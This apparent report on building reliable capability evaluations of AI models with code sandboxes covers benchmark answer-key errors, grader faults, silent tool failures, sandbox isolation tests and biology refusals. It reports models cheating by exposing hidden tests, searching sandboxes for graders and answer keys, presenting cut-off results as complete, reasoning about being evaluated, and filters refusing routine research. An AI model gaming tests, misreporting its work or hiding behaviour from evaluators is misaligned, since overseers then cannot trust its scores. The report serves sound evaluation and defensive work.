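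Running a reference solution in the sandbox won't catch a wrong answer key if the evaluator wrote the solution to match the key. To catch that, someone has to work out the answer from the data independently. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* did this for part of BAISBench, a benchmark of 193 multiple-choice questions drawn from published single-cell studies. The paper identified 22 questions that a single calculation on the supplied data could decide. For four of them, the data did not support the benchmark's answer. In one of the four, two cell types tied, and in another, the gene in question was missing from the files.

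A model could lose the mark by analysing those files correctly and gain it by remembering the published paper. The other 171 questions couldn't be checked in this way, so four out of 22 isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark, but it is high enough to justify checking every answer key before using a benchmark to judge a model. Two of the other 18 checked questions also allowed a second reasonable analysis, which a grader with one fixed answer would mark wrong.

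Evaluators can test the grader by submitting answers they already know to be right or wrong. On the plasmid question, it should accept "3", "three" and "3 sites", and reject an empty answer and the earlier wrong count of 2. For tasks with many valid answers, such as primer design, the test set needs several correct designs that are very different from the reference.

### Sorting the failures

A pilot runs a few models of different strengths on the tasks before the scored runs begin. Someone then reads the transcripts, starting with tasks that every model failed and tasks where a weak model succeeded but a strong one didn't. Each failure needs a cause, because only some of them are evidence about the model:

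| What the transcript shows | Source of the failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs but ignores the circular shape of the plasmid | Model | Count it as wrong |
| Biopython won't load, although the instructions list it | Environment | Install it and rerun |
| The system kills the run during a brief memory spike | Environment | Raise the kill limit and rerun |
| The harness cuts off a long output before the line with the answer | Environment | Raise the output limit, or warn the model about it |
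| The model submits "three sites" and the grader accepts only "3" | Grader | Fix the grader and regrade |
| The model calls a tool wrongly until time runs out | Model or environment | Compare the calls with the tool's description |

The last row comes from a case in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI company Reflection. Its model, Beam, attempted the DNA fragment task from ABC-Bench 30 times and passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, or 82.1%. The other two reached the time limit after the model repeatedly called tools with incorrect arguments, and Reflection excluded them from the score. Counting them as failures would give 76.7%. They belong in the score if the tool descriptions were clear, because the mistakes were then the model's, but if the descriptions were confusing, the task needs fixing and all the models need another run.

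Reflection also found a fault in how its grader read answers. On three multiple-choice biology tests, the answer template used a word beginning with a dollar sign as a placeholder for the letters the model chose. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the grader treated those answers as missing. Reflection removed the dollar sign from every model's answers before grading. Otherwise, the fault would have affected models with and without tools, making them appear to know less biology than they did.

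A language model that grades answers can distort the score by failing to grade some of them. When Inspect Evals reran the LitQA3 questions from Laurent and colleagues with GPT-5.2, the grading model refused to grade nine of the 168 answers. Inspect Evals excluded those nine, which gave a score of 79.9%. Counting them as wrong would have given 75.6%, a drop of more than 4 percentage points caused by the grader rather than GPT-5.2.

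Evaluators can't read every transcript when there are thousands of runs, so they often use a language model to sort them first. That model needs enough of each transcript to sort it correctly. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, the model that judged the quality of each analysis received only the first 1,200 characters of any tool output, and only the first and last 20,000 characters of any transcript longer than 40,000. A judge with these limits would be poorly suited to finding environment errors, because Python prints the reason for a crash at the end of the error message, which the cutoff can remove. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the sorted runs against the full transcripts.

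### Failures without an error message

Some environment faults leave no sign in the transcript. In a silent failure, a call appears to succeed but returns incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without warning. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for these failures in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases and programs. On this platform, the model sends a request to a wrapper, a small piece of code that translates the request and passes it to the database's programming interface (API), which queries the database.

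The researchers used a language model to compare each tool's website, documentation, API and wrapper, and to suggest where information might get lost. They then tested those places with realistic requests, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand for 15 databases and tools. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, including 52 that arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

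ClinVar, a public archive of human genetic variants, is a typical example. Several laboratories may submit a classification for the same variant, and only some submissions count towards the overall verdict. ClinVar's API returns a field that identifies those that count, but the ToolUniverse wrapper dropped it. A model using the wrapper could not tell which submissions counted and received no warning that the field was missing.

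In a few cases the model received everything it needed and misread it. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, gives each result a score of

```
−10 × log10(Q)
```

where Q measures statistical significance and smaller values are stronger. A score of 50 therefore means a Q of 0.00001. The model described the score as a general measure of confidence, which in a benchmark would be the model's own mistake if the documentation was available to it.

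The agent usually reported obvious faults, such as a failed login, but it often presented cut-off results as complete. Anyone who relies on transcripts can therefore easily mistake a silent failure for a success.

The confirmed failures make up 46% of the test cases, but each case targeted a suspected fault, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading the proportions as typical of scientific tools. The agent also ran on a small Gemini model, and a stronger one might have noticed more. But even a strong model can't read a field that the wrapper has removed, and would have to get the information some other way. Evaluators can catch many of these faults before the pilot by requesting the same few records through each tool and on the database's website, then comparing the number of results, the fields and the effect of each filter.

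### Fixing and rerunning

After fixing the sandbox, evaluators need to rerun every model on the affected tasks, including the models that passed. If they rerun only the failures, only the models that failed get another attempt, and scores can only go up. A fix can also cause new failures, because a package update that repairs one model's program might break another's.

A higher score after a sandbox fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a 2-point improvement could be chance. It is better to check the transcripts to confirm that the error is gone.

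Fixing defective tasks can change scores substantially without changing which model comes first. Benchmarks can have defects in their instructions and graders, and their environments also change as outside software is updated after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated checks and a language model as judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the defects were fixed, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order).

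People could probably have relied on the faulty version to choose between two models, but they could not have used it to compare a model with a fixed danger threshold, because a model that scored 12 points too low might have appeared to be safely under the threshold.

When a benchmark has published results, evaluators can check a new set-up by trying to reproduce some of them. Inspect Evals reran GPT-5.2 on six parts of LABBench2 in various set-ups, and each score was within one standard error of the published one. On LitQA3 with tools, the new score was 79.9% and the published score was 81.5%. On CloningQA both were 28.6%, but with only 14 tasks the standard error was 12.5 percentage points, so the exact match is partly luck. Two set-ups can also agree because they share a fault, so evaluators still need the reference solutions.

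### Answers within the model's reach

Other faults raise scores, and these are harder to notice because evaluators rarely investigate a correct answer. The model may find a published solution online, as Liu and Han's coding agents often did before the researchers blocked the network. An evaluator may also leave the answer key, the grading program or an earlier run's output in a folder that the model can read.

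Small traces in files can reveal to an agent that its data has been altered. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* altered data files to test whether models would change their answers to match, for example by swapping the measurements for two genes. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. The single-cell files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original values. The researchers then passed every file, including the unaltered ones, through one program that removed these traces. Each run also started in a new sandbox with a random folder name, inside a parent folder whose contents the agent couldn't list.

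They then audited all 2,944 runs, which contained 16,091 tool calls. They checked for attempts to open files outside the sandbox, searches of the whole file system, material from the benchmark's answers, and any network use, including package installation. The audit flagged none of the runs, which is good evidence that the models didn't use any of the obvious routes. But this kind of audit can find only the routes that somebody thought to look for, and the stored file name shows how easily people overlook one.

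Reflection examined the transcripts from its ABC-Bench runs and found that several models had discussed how the grader might work. Inkling 1T searched the sandbox for hidden instructions and evaluation scripts. Beam searched for file names that suggested graders, rubrics, tests or expected answers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, none of the searches found anything that could have helped. GLM-5.2 solved every fragment design task without searching, so searching was not necessary for a high score.

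Listing the files in a new folder is a sensible first step and isn't cheating. Searching for "expected answers" is different, and because of such searches, evaluators should assume a model will find any answer key they leave behind. They can test for this by putting a decoy answer key with a distinctive wrong answer where the model shouldn't be able to read it. If that answer turns up in a transcript, the sandbox has a leak.

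A model can also answer correctly without using the data, because it already knows the biology. On the 18 BAISBench questions, the Claude models in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* averaged 95% with the data files and 83% without them. For a question about which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, the researchers deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway. This broke no rule, but it didn't show that the model could analyse the file.

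Auditing transcripts for cheating would not flag this run. Running the questions without the data shows whether the model can answer without analysing it, and hiding the gene names can make that harder. In ten questions, the researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data barely changed, so the recoded questions could test analysis. This fix won't suit a task where recognising the gene is part of the work.

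### Gaming the grader

A model may also score well by exploiting the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts behaviour as cheating if it raises the result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using methods that the task forbids.

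METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
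|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and raises the upper end of the interval to 11,400 hours.

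Fixing the environment and rerunning the tasks is better than any scoring rule, because the model then has to solve the task or fail. If there is no time, evaluators should report the score under all three treatments. METR fell back on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, and judged from them that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

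METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Clear rules in the instructions may reduce cheating, though the loophole will remain. A low rate of detected cheating isn't fully reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment in its transcripts, and METR worries that future models may appear to behave better because they have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators can partly protect against this by checking the files and network logs as well as the model's messages, since a model can more easily leave an action out of its messages than out of a log it can't edit.

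### Testing the isolation

In 2026, misconfigured evaluations let models reach the computer systems of real organisations, although the evaluators had believed that their tests were contained. Even when a configuration file is set to turn the network off, only a test can establish whether the sandbox is actually disconnected.

Evaluators should test the sandbox's restrictions from inside it, with the same permissions as the model. They try to open an outside website, install a package, read a file on the host computer and read another run's folder. Every forbidden attempt should fail and be logged. Evaluators need to repeat the test after each configuration change, and separately for each harness, since harnesses may connect to the network in different ways.

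One network block may not be enough to isolate a sandbox. For Biomni, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* stopped the sandbox from looking up the address of any site except the model's provider, and also routed programs' web requests through a proxy that didn't work. These measures stop ordinary downloads, but in principle a program that already knows a site's numeric address could ignore the proxy and try to connect directly. The isolation test should therefore include an attempt to connect to a numeric address.

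For tasks that need the internet, the evaluator has to limit the sandbox to an approved list of sites and test that it can't reach others. Someone also needs to watch the traffic during each run and be able to stop the run.

### An acceptance checklist

Even careful evaluators lose some runs to environment errors, and the share they lose limits the precision of the result. Suppose a model scores 70% with tools, and environment errors ended another 5.8% of its runs, all of which the grader counted as wrong. In a working sandbox, the model could have scored between 70% and 75.8%. That uncertainty matters little if tools appear to add 18 percentage points, but it could hide a gain of 3 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

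Before accepting a set of scores, evaluators should be able to confirm each of these points:

- The reference solution passes every task in the final sandbox, and known wrong answers fail.
- Someone has worked out the answer keys independently from the supplied data.
- Every model has opened each type of file, run code and read the output.
- The records give exact versions of the packages, databases, questions and grader.
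- Raising the memory and time limits moderately doesn't change the score by more than chance.
- The instructions match what the sandbox contains.
- People have read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones, for every model.
- The report gives the share of runs lost to environment errors, for each model and condition, and that share is small compared with the difference it claims.
- Every model has rerun the affected tasks since the last fix.
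- A run without the data files shows how many questions the model can answer from memory.
- The evaluators chose a rule for scoring cheating before they saw the results, and they report how much the score depends on it.
- Attempts to break out of the sandbox from inside have failed, in every harness.

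## When tools make results worse

A model may do worse with tools than without them even when the sandbox works properly. Usually this means a lower score, but sometimes the score rises while the reasoning behind the answers gets weaker.

### Calculating instead of reasoning

A model that can run Python may treat a question as a computation even when the question calls for a proof or a judgment. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, November 2025) gives an example from competition mathematics. The problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that checked each set up to a limit and found three that worked, starting at 1, 2 and 6. It concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

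They are the only solutions, but a search with a limit can't prove it. The proof also needs a short step showing that in any set that starts above 6, two of the products always add up to more than the third, however the numbers are paired.

The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems on which Python helps but can't do the whole job. They tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without the company's own code interpreter:

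| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Reasoning comparisons won by the no-tool solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |

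For the last column, GPT-5 compared a model's two solutions to the same problem, shown in random order. It judged only solutions with correct final answers. It rated the severity of each solution's errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic from 0 to 5. The solution with the lower average won, and ties went to the one with clearer reasoning.

The no-tool solution won more often for five of the seven models. GPT-4.1-mini had the largest gap, 58.6% to 41.4%. On average, solutions with tools left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solution, 48.8% compared with 46.2%. With tools, models made fewer arithmetic errors, but nearly all of them made more errors of logic, assumption and strategy.

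Tool access weakened the models' reasoning but raised accuracy for six of the seven, by as much as 19.3 percentage points for o4-mini. A capability evaluation that grades final answers would correctly record an improvement. The weaker reasoning matters when someone has to rely on the argument itself, for example to check a proof or defend a decision.

The evidence for weaker reasoning is only moderately strong. Across the seven models, the no-tool solution won only 52.4% of comparisons. A judge that favors clear written steps may also mark down a solution that does its work in code, even if it contains no mistake. The with-tools solutions won more often for only two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which also gained the most accuracy from tools. The researchers found code replacing reasoning in 54.3% of the solutions they read, but these were the ten from each model that their measures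 had flagged as most suspect.

Biology has similar cases, though it is less clear that the tools caused them. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues gave models working in a sandbox data on whether an antibody still worked against a new COVID-19 variant. Two kinds of binding test disagreed, and the data couldn't show which was right, so the correct answer was to wait for another experiment. Claude Opus 5 rejected the antibody on all eight graded attempts, often after naming the missing experiment. The models weren't also tested without tools, so Opus 5 might have made the same mistake in text alone. DISSECT's lower scores with code tools on reasoning tasks are more direct evidence, but they come from very few tasks.

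### Trusting a program that is wrong

A model can also choose a sensible calculation, write a faulty program for it and submit whatever it outputs. In *Benchmarking Spatiotemporal Reasoning in LLMs and Reasoning Models*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to answer questions about space and time either directly or by writing Python. They found that writing Python greatly improved some results and greatly worsened others.

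In one task, the model has to estimate an object's position from the distances reported by four sensors on a 10-by-10 grid. Code cut the error by 98% to 99% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's chat model. It cut o3-mini's by only 12%, because o3-mini was already accurate without code.

The tracking tasks are harder because the object moves and some sensors drop out. Code raised the error in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and tracking task. The largest increase for o3-mini was 354%, on a task about estimating when events happened along the object's path. That percentage overstates the harm, since o3-mini's error on the task was small without code.

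A tracking program written by o4-mini estimated each position by starting from a guess and adjusting it until it fitted the sensor readings. The first two estimates were close to the true positions, but the third diverged to (−12246, 32902), far outside the grid. A check that both coordinates lay between 0 and 10 would have caught the mistake. Quan and colleagues dropped the top and bottom quarter of results before comparing code with direct answers, so the percentages above leave out the worst failures of this kind.

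Code also lowered scores on questions that depended on knowledge. All five models did worse with code when asked, for example, whether a police station lies within a certain distance of a landmark. The sandbox had geometry and numerical packages but no map, so a program could only use locations that the model supplied from memory.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may check their output better. The prompt also required a Python function, so the models couldn't choose to answer directly. The study is good evidence that a faulty program can replace a good answer with a bad one, but it doesn't show how often this would happen today with an optional sandbox.

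Models can also trust search results too much. According to *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a model may know the right value of an identifier but abandon it when a search returns a different one. If the search finds nothing, the model may leave the answer blank even though it could have answered from memory.

### Running out of turns

Every tool call uses a turn and adds text to the conversation. If the model reaches the limit on either before it submits an answer, it gets no marks for anything it has worked out.

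Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* using PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions whose answers the program can compute. Each model had 24 steps to write an input file, run the simulation, read the results and save the letter of its answer. PHREEQC is not Python, but the model follows the same loop of writing, running and reading as in a Python sandbox.

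Five of the six models gained 15.0 to 41.5 percentage points over their better no-tool score. The sixth, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, fell from 40.5% without tools to 23.5% with them. The simulation's output can be hundreds of thousands of characters long, so the harness saved it to a file and showed the model an outline with line numbers. Gemini had to open the sections it needed one at a time, and it often ran out of steps before saving an answer. When the harness instead put up to 100,000 characters of output directly into the conversation, Gemini scored 47.0%, higher than it had without tools.

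GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also did better with the output in the conversation, by 9.5 and 7.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the outline, which needed 11% to 57% fewer input tokens. An evaluator who chose the outline because it suited the strongest models would have underestimated the others.

Zhang, Qomi and colleagues also argue that tools cost even the successful models something, because each of the five got 10 to 32 questions wrong with tools that it had answered correctly without them. Their counts support a simpler explanation, which is that many of the correct no-tool answers were lucky guesses. There were four options, and the models' scores when they answered directly were only 27% to 42%. If a model had merely guessed an answer correctly, that success would tell us nothing about how it would do on the same question with tools.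 It would then do about equally well with tools on the questions it had got right and on those it had got wrong:

| Model | With-tools score on questions it had got right | With-tools score on questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.3% of 84 | 83.6% of 116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% of 74 | 82.5% of 126 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% of 54 | 75.3% of 146 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.4% of 55 | 53.1% of 145 |
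| GPT-5.1 | 59.0% of 78 | 50.8% of 122 |

The two columns are close for most of the models, and GPT-5.4's difference of about 10 points could be due to chance, since one group has only 54 questions. The lost questions are therefore weak evidence that tools did harm. Gemini's loss is much stronger evidence, because its total score fell and changing the output format reversed the drop.

### Calls the model doesn't need

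Models often use tools on questions they could answer without them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied this with GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Each model answered every question eight times without tools. The researchers called a question simple for a model if at least half of that model's answers were right, and complex otherwise. They then let each model decide when to use tools.

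For the six leading models, tools lowered the average score on simple questions from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on complex ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. On simple questions, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.3% to 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 98.0% to 86.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's improved slightly. The six models averaged 0.53 tool calls per simple question and 0.58 per complex one, so their tool use hardly varied with difficulty.

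Chance somewhat inflates both effects. A question was more likely to count as simple if the model happened to do well on it without tools, and those same answers were then used for the no-tool score. Using a fresh set of no-tool answers for the score would have removed this bias. The bias is probably small for the simple questions, because models got most of them right nearly every time.

Unnecessary calls may not explain the whole drop either. GPT-5.2 made only about one call for every ten simple questions, yet its score fell by 4.3 points. For the calls alone to cause that drop, at least four in ten of the questions with a call would have had to go from right to wrong, which seems too many for school arithmetic. Something else about the with-tools condition, such as its prompt, may have lowered scores on questions where the model made no call.

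Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, designed an experiment that can separate these effects. They took GSM8K questions, added irrelevant but plausible details to most of them, and introduced the parts of a tool set-up one at a time:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style prompt, but no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
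| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Tool calls to a working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The prompt alone lowered Qwen3-32B's score by almost 13 percentage points. With a working calculator, all three models still scored 14 to 33 points lower than when they solved the problems in words. GPT-4.1-mini also fell from 93.2% to 75.4% on the original questions, without the irrelevant details, so those details weren't the main reason for the drop.

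The researchers attribute the drop between the second and third rows to the tool-calling procedure, and the rise between the third and fourth to the calculator. The third row probably exaggerates both effects, because a model that asks a calculator for a sum and gets nothing useful back has to cope with a broken calculator as well as the procedure. The overall loss doesn't depend on the third row.

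These are small or older models, and a calculator is a poor substitute for Python. The loss also depended on the task. On questions that required finding facts in several passages of text, the same models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points with tools.

Unnecessary tool calls waste time and money, but they don't always lower the score. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two agents that work with images. Of the problems they solved with tools, 93.2% for one agent and 96.0% for the other were also solved in at least one no-tool setting. Many of the agents' calls merely confirmed an answer.

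### Refusals that look like failures

Biology questions add refusals, a cause that has nothing to do with reasoning.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 107 biological tasks, with three attempts at each. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers do. The other 46 were invented requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data.

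The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. On routine tasks, for instance, the filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts, and the model declined another 4%. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this to mean that the filters react more to the wording of a request than to the biology behind it.

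The researchers identified filter refusals by the fixed message or code that each provider returns, and used a second language model to find the tested model's own refusals in the transcripts. About 500 of the 5,136 runs left no usable output. They counted these as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat higher.

Tools could plausibly increase refusals, because a filter that checks the output of each tool call has more chances to block a long run. A filter with an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each message would stop 26% of runs with 30 messages. Wang and colleagues saw blocks triggered by the input or output of a tool call, but very rarely.

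Wintermute and colleagues ran every task with tools, so their results can't show whether tools caused any of the refusals. DISSECT provides better evidence, though from only a few tasks, because it found refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed the tools. Refusals also depend heavily on the subject of the task. Liu and colleagues report that three models refused every attempt at one ABC-Bench task, while only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts at the laboratory robot task. *RefusalBench* (2026) isolates the effect of the subject by using sets of three prompts that differ only in the biological target. Evaluators could isolate the effect of tools in the same way, by repeating a request and changing only the available tools.

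Refusals can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability, whatever causes them. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness passed 50.3% of the attempts it didn't refuse, the best result of 22 combinations. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 42.3% and fell behind Grok 4.6, which rarely refused and scored 44.1%. Counting refusals as failures lowered scores by 0 to 14 percentage points across all the combinations. If the tools triggered a filter, a comparison with a no-tool run could show a drop of that size even though the model's ability hadn't changed.

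Excluding refusals from scores can also mislead. On one group of 13 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 100% of its graded attempts in the Pi harness but only 58% in Claude Code. The gap arose because the model refused tasks in Pi that it attempted and failed in Claude Code, which excluded them from its Pi score. When refusals were counted as failures, it scored 38% in Pi and 36% in Claude Code.

### Are the tools really to blame?

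Much of the evidence fits the view that these losses come from a poor set-up or from models that weren't properly trained to use tools, rather than from the tools themselves. For example, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's loss on the chemistry questions was a set-up problem, since it disappeared when the harness presented the same output differently.

Training also helps. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to prefer solutions that used code as an aid over solutions that relied on the code's output. The trained model's reasoning was better than that of the original model with tools in 58.2% of comparisons, and its accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.6%. Adding one sentence to the prompt that told the model to treat code results only as hints also improved the reasoning but lowered accuracy to 25.1%. Zeng and colleagues trained one model on correct answers that used few tool calls. Its tool use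 fell by 82.8%, and its accuracy improved by 3%.

But training a model to use tools doesn't guarantee that it will use them well. Of the models trained for tool use in the same study, SimpleTIR-7B improved on both simple and complex questions, while ReTool-32B lost about 6 percentage points on simple ones and did not improve on complex ones. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, and Zeng and colleagues found that it made models call tools more often. Two strong, recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also did worse on simple questions when they had tools.

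Evaluators can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If the set-up is at fault, the same model's score should recover in another harness, with more turns or with a different output format. If the model lacks training, a better-trained one should avoid the loss in the same set-up. If a loss persists through both changes and is larger than the difference between two identical runs, that would be good evidence that tools themselves hurt performance on that kind of question. None of the drops described here has been shown to meet both conditions, so most are probably avoidable. The evidence that tools weaken written reasoning is somewhat stronger, because the effect appeared in GPT-5 as well as in weaker models.

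If tool use lowers a model's performance and the evaluator doesn't prevent the avoidable part of that loss, the score will understate what the model can do. Running the same questions without tools can reveal the loss, especially if the evaluator compares scores separately for each kind of question. If the no-tool score is higher for one kind, and stays higher on new questions of that kind, it is the better estimate of the model's ability on them.

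The no-tool and with-tools tests need to run at about the same time, because filters change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google introduced a new filter. An evaluator who ran the no-tool test before that change and the with-tools test after it could have blamed the tools for the added refusals.

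In the with-tools condition, evaluators should tell the model that it may answer without running code. This won't stop all unnecessary calls, but the model won't have to use code on questions that don't need it. The harness can also warn the model when few turns remain and ask for its best answer, so that a model that has already worked out the answer doesn't run out of turns before giving it.

If the score with tools is still lower, a third run with the tool-style prompt but no tools shows whether the prompt is the cause. Evaluators should count refusals caused by the filter separately from the model's own refusals, because the two have different remedies. A developer can loosen a filter for an approved tester, but a model that refuses on its own may need a different prompt or further training before its capabilities can be measured.

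## What no-tool tests miss in biological risk assessment

The argument that no-tool tests can leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The risk from a model depends on what a determined user can get from it.
2. A determined user can give the model a sandbox at little cost.
3. On some tasks that matter for biological risk, a sandbox raises the model's performance.
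4. A model can therefore score below a safety threshold without tools and pass it once a user equips it.

In the invented test of 200 questions, the model scored 52% without tools and 70% with them. Suppose human experts average 60% on the same questions, and a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that matches them. Without tools, the model scores 8 percentage points below the experts, so the developer, relying on the no-tool test, releases it with ordinary safeguards. A user who adds a sandbox then has a model that scores 10 points above the experts.

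A larger test wouldn't fix this. With 200 questions, the 95% interval around the no-tool score is about 45% to 59%, so the evaluator can already say with some confidence that the model is below expert level. Using 2,000 questions would make the evaluator more confident of that, but the model with tools would still be above the threshold.

The gap between the two scores can change the decision, but only when the threshold falls between them. If the experts averaged 45% or 75%, both tests would lead to the same decision.

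A model's score with tools should also be compared with a baseline from experts who had tools, because an expert average depends on what the experts had to work with. Experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, those experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. If the experts in the invented example had worked without software, they might have scored 80% with it, and the model's 70% with tools would no longer match expert performance.

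### What a determined user can get

The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) considers a user with a background in the life sciences but no expertise in specialist biological software. Some real users are more skilled. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. These people were working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it couldn't assert that they intended harm.

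A user also has to get past the model's safeguards, which a capability evaluation deliberately sets aside. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports the highest biology scores across several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests.

It makes sense to measure capability separately from safeguards, because a developer can change the safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A biology score from the form with stronger safeguards would be a poor measure of what the other form can do.

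Refusals also don't mean that a user can't get help. Lee and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused far less often than closed ones. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that when the model refused one of the ABC-Bench tasks, it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

### What a sandbox costs

A bare Python interpreter costs almost nothing. Lee and colleagues ran their tests with Inspect, which is free, and used its built-in agent. One of their two biological programs was an AI model for designing proteins, whose smallest version ran on an ordinary processor.

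Some set-ups in developers' own tests cost more than a Python sandbox. For one biology test, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a powerful graphics processor (GPU), up to 24 hours of computing and an allowance of two million tokens. A small laboratory could probably afford this, but it takes more effort and money than opening a chat window. The premise about cost is therefore very strong for Python but somewhat weaker for specialised computing.

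Even without a sandbox, a user can ask a text-only model for a script, run it on their own computer and paste back any error message, much as a person did when testing scripts on the ABC-Bench robot. After open-ended conversations with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's experts thought the model might help experienced people by guiding their use of biological design software.

Removing the sandbox from a chat product protects less than it might seem to, because users can still run the model's scripts themselves. Nobody runs the scripts in a no-tool test, so removing the sandbox doesn't make the no-tool score a better measure of risk. A model whose user runs its scripts would probably score closer to the with-tools result.

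How much the sandbox matters depends on the user. Someone who already uses Biopython gains little from a model that can count cut sites. They may instead need the model's biological judgement, which a no-tool test can measure fairly well. For someone who can't program, much of the model's value may come from writing, running and repairing the code.

### Questions on which a sandbox adds little

Questions about laboratory problems, such as why a cell culture died, depend mainly on knowledge and judgement, which Python can't supply. Preliminary results from DISSECT suggest that code tools can even lower scores on such tasks.

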